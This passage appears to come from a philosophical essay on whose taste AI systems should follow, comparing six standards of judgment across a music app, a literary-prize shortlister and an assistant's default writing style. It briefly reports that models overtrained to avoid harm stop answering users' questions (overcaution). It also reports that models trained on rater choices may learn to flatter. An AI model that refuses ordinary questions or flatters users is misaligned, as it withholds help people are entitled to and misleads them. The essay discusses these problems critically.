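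Information also works differently in fiction than in deciding who gets a kidney, where facts about a patient's health don't spoil the choice. Suppose 40% of readers choose the fault log with no help, 52% after a hint that the gaps matter, and 45% after a full explanation that spoils the discovery. The last group knows the most, but it isn't obvious that a developer should use its verdict.

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg treat the observer's verdict as evidence of what is right and want doctors to keep making the decisions. They also argue that the public has some right to have its values represented in public hospitals because it pays for them, even if experts sometimes judge better.

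### Norms for a role

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that preferences should not be the target of alignment. They accept scoring options on a single scale for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people are usually willing to weigh cost against quality. But people's preferences change over a lifetime, sometimes deliberately, as when someone practices an art to appreciate it better. Appealing to informed preferences helps only when the person changes by learning something, so it doesn't settle a case like Helen's, where neither order of study leaves her better informed.

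Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose aligning each AI system with norms that suit its role. A good assistant admits uncertainty about what the user wants. When two options are hard to compare, it helps the user make an informed choice without pretending to know which is best. It lets the user's values develop without manipulating them, and it respects other people's values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think existing training already works somewhat like this, since annotators' choices provide data about a norm when they judge whether a response is helpful or harmless, as they usually do, rather than report what they would personally like.

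In one of their examples, most users might say they would enjoy a model that can produce copyrighted short stories. Those answers are good evidence of what users would enjoy, but they don't settle whether a company should offer such a model, and copyright holders might deserve a veto.

In Ruth's case, this leads to much the same behavior as Yudkowsky's rule for friends, and the assistant wouldn't need to know which of her possible future selves was the real authority.

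But a system's role often determines whom it serves without determining what is good. It's true that a good prize reader picks the best novels, but this doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which novels are best. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize ideal observer theories as hard to put into practice, yet a prize reader's role seems to require some such theory, or at least Hume's.

People also have to agree on the norms. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them, which is quite different from what companies do now. Schuster and Kilov argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025) that the leading methods, including RLHF and training on written principles, give people neither sufficient reason to believe a controversial moral output nor a political reason to accept it. The same reasons are missing when the controversy is over taste, such as the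 rhythm of a sentence, though the stakes are lower.

### Progress without an ideal

Perhaps developers can make progress without choosing any ideal. Pattison (2025), in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, contrasts two approaches to justice. Ideal theory, which he associates with John Rawls, starts by describing a perfectly just society, while non-ideal theory starts with actual injustices and aims to reduce them. Pattison argues that RLHF is non-ideal, since annotators only say which of two responses is better or less harmful, and that it has still made chatbots much less likely to produce toxic speech.

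Two of his arguments apply well to taste. The first is that moving closer to an ideal in one respect can make things worse. People in a perfectly just society might be completely open with each other, but abolishing privacy now would probably do harm. Similarly, an ideal story might contain no familiar devices, but cutting the dead line from the operator story would leave it without an ending.

The ideal may also be redundant. If we call a critic ideal for being perceptive, experienced and fair, we can compare two actual critics on those qualities without imagining a perfect one. A developer hiring annotators could compare candidates this way.

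In the usual objection, justice is like the highest peak in a mountain range, and someone who only ever walks uphill may end up on a much lower one. Pattison replies that the ideal will change as AI changes society, and that reducing harm is more like climbing out of a pit, which has many routes out.

Nearly everyone agrees that fixing garbled plots and ungrammatical sentences improves fiction. Among better stories, majority judgments may not produce a consistent ranking. With the three groups of readers whose majorities formed a cycle, a developer who started with story A and accepted every change that a majority approved would move to C, then to B, and then back to A.

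Avoiding faults isn't enough either. Pattison notes that models trained too long to avoid harm stop answering users' questions. A writer trained only to avoid bad sentences might become just as cautious and produce unobjectionable prose that nobody wants to read.

### Three systems and six standards

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, suggests asking whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost. The answers depend on what the system is used for. Of three hypothetical AI systems, one chooses a record for Nadia, who plays the same dozen soul albums while she cooks. Another reads the 400 novels entered for a literary prize and passes 40 to the judges. The third is an assistant with millions of users, and its developer has to set its default writing style.

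| Standard | Nadia's record | The prize | The default style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual user | Another soul album | Whatever the organizer likes | Whatever each user likes |
| Average rater | A current hit | The most popular novels | The style that wins most comparisons |
| Expert | An album that critics praise | Novels that editors admire | An experienced editor's house style |
| True judge | An album that has lasted, or one as good | Novels that good critics jointly admire | Several good styles, with no winner |
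| Ideal observer | The best album, whoever is listening | The best novels, whoever wrote them | One style only if every such observer prefers it |
| Idealized advisor | What an informed Nadia would want her to hear tonight | A different list for each reader | A different style for each user |

The six standards agree about a lot. All of them would almost certainly rule out a recording that skips, a novel whose chapters are accidentally out of order, and an assistant that nobody can understand. They conflict about the better candidates, the ones a developer has to choose between.

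### A record for Nadia

Nadia's own taste has the strongest claim here, because she is the one who has to listen. Critics and other listeners have no right to decide what she hears in her kitchen, but they can supply evidence about what she would enjoy, especially when the app knows little about her.

If the app only repeats what she already likes, the cost is a kind of flattery. It treats her present taste as beyond improvement. Suppose a familiar album gives her an evening worth 7 out of 10. An unfamiliar jazz album has a 30% chance of becoming a favorite, which would make tonight and 19 later evenings worth 9 each. Otherwise tonight is worth 4, and she goes back to soul. For tonight alone, the jazz album has an expected value of 5.5 (0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4), so an app that maximizes tonight's rating won't suggest it. Over all 20 evenings, the expected gain from trying it is

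0.3 × 20 × 2 − 0.7 × 3 = 9.9

An informed advisor might therefore want her to try the jazz album, although she would probably dislike it. If the app suggests the album and explains why, she can easily ignore it. But hiding her soul albums for her own good would be paternalistic, because it would take the decision away from her, and the 9.9 points don't justify that. She also may not want an app trying to improve her taste while she cooks.

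### A shortlist for a prize

No one person's private enjoyment should decide a literary prize. If an AI judge learned the organizer's taste, it would pick whatever pleased the organizer, and most entrants would reasonably feel cheated. A popular vote would be fine for a readers' prize, but not for a prize meant for the best novel.

Hume's true judges fit that promise best. The ideal observer adds useful precautions, such as hiding authors' names and varying the order in which the program compares novels. The idealized advisor is little help, because each reader has a different one.

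Prize judges try to identify the best novel entered, and their vote decides which one wins because the entrants accepted the rules. The vote doesn't make the winner the best novel. A brilliant critic who isn't on the panel may be right that the judges chose badly, but can't give the prize to somebody else. Coyne mentions the philosopher David Estlund's comparison of political representatives to juries, whose verdicts people have reason to accept both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how they are chosen. Prize judges likewise have two kinds of claim, one from their skill and one from the entrants' consent.

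The program has neither unless the organizers show that it is skilled and tell entrants that they use it. Even a skilled program can reject good novels. If each of the six best novels has an independent 90% chance of reaching the judges, all six reach them only 53% of the time (0.9⁶). The judges won't notice what is missing, so they should also read a random sample of the rejected novels.

A shortlist also depends on how the judges combine their votes. Suppose six of ten judges prefer every tender novel to every restrained one, and the other four prefer the reverse. If the majority fills each of six places, all six novels will be tender. Sharing the places in proportion would give four tender and two restrained. If the disagreement is blameless, the mixed list seems fairer, and readers can learn more from it about what the judges admired.

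The obvious drawback is that experts decide, and the panel may be tired of endings that most readers still love. This is tolerable when many prizes have different panels, but much less so if they all use the same program. Suppose an unusual novel has a 20% chance of reaching any one shortlist. With ten independent panels, it has an 89% chance of reaching at least one (1 − 0.8¹⁰). If the ten prizes share a program that makes the same decision each time, the chance is still 20%.

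### The assistant's default style

Coyne thinks the designers should usually decide an assistant's style, because there is no objective fact about whether it should sound excited or neutral, and the company has a legitimate interest in how its product sounds. Annotators can provide evidence of what customers like, but the company has no moral duty to let the public decide. For other matters, Coyne would use expert evidence on factual accuracy and evidence of community standards on offensiveness, and would give representative annotators authority on political controversies.

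That seems right for the assistant's own voice, but the company has a much weaker claim to decide how the assistant writes a eulogy or a job application in the user's name. Scale is also a concern. *Industry Self-Flagging and the Insufficiency Critique of Alignment* (Umbrello, 2026) quotes Pope Leo XIV's warning that the moral vision of those who control AI will become the "invisible infrastructure" of these systems. The Pope was writing about morality, but a default prose style could spread in the same unnoticed way.

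Using the average rater's choice as the standard gives the minority a default they don't prefer. If 60% of users prefer a warm style and 40% a plain one, the warm style becomes the default for everybody. If there were an easy way to switch and half of the 40% used it, 80% of users would get the style they prefer.

Warmth can also turn into flattery, which Prolific's participants seemed to favor slightly, so a model trained on such choices may learn to flatter. The question annotators are asked matters here, because someone asked "Which response do you prefer?" may pick the one that praises their business plan, but may say no when asked whether the assistant should praise weak business plans. Coyne leaves open whether flattery partly results from developers using the wrong model of annotation.

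Hume counted the choice between concise and ornamented writing among the "innocent" preferences, which no standard can decide, so an editor's expertise can't show that either style is better. An editor could still remove muddle and empty phrases from any style. But a developer who imposed the editor's love of short sentences on everyone would be enforcing one person's temperament.

Sameness is the hardest problem to deal with, because it can arise without any user noticing. Suppose 150 of the 200 applicants for a job use the assistant to write their cover letters. Each of the 150 gets a better letter than they would have written alone, and each might choose it again with full information. But the hiring manager reads 150 letters that sound alike. A standard based on what each user wants, or would want if informed, doesn't count the manager's boredom or the applicants' loss when nobody stands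 out. An impartial observer who considered everyone affected would count both, which is an advantage of that standard here. A developer could look at large samples of the assistant's writing together and vary its default style.

### Could one standard govern all three?

The best candidate is probably people's informed preference about who should judge, rather than about which record or novel to choose. An informed Nadia would want the app to follow her taste, with occasional suggestions. Informed entrants and readers would want skilled, impartial judges for the prize. Informed users would want a clear default that they could change. On this view, the same standard supports all three arrangements and explains why each has a different judge. It also fits Gabriel's hope for principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

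This proposal is attractive, but informed people may not agree as much as it requires. Experimental novelists and bestselling novelists could understand a prize perfectly and still want different judging panels. *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* questions the assumption, common in work on AI alignment, that rational people would converge on the same values under ideal conditions. If they wouldn't, we need a fair way to combine their views, and informed preference doesn't supply one. Coherent extrapolated volition would have the same problem wherever people's extrapolated wishes still differed.

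Imagined agreement is also weaker than actual agreement. The judges' decision binds the entrants because they sent in their novels knowing the rules. If the organizers had secretly entered a novel that its author had left in a drawer, they couldn't defend themselves by saying a well-informed author would have agreed.

Pattison's point about redundancy also applies here. Informed entrants would presumably favor the panel because its members are experienced, read carefully and have no friends among the authors. Those are already good reasons to favor it, so imagining the entrants' choice adds little.

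Informed preference may still be useful for ruling out an arrangement. Suppose the organizers explained to the entrants that the program tends to reject novels without dialogue, and most entrants objected, including those whose novels are full of it. The organizers would have a strong reason to stop using the program, even if the entrants couldn't agree on what should replace it.
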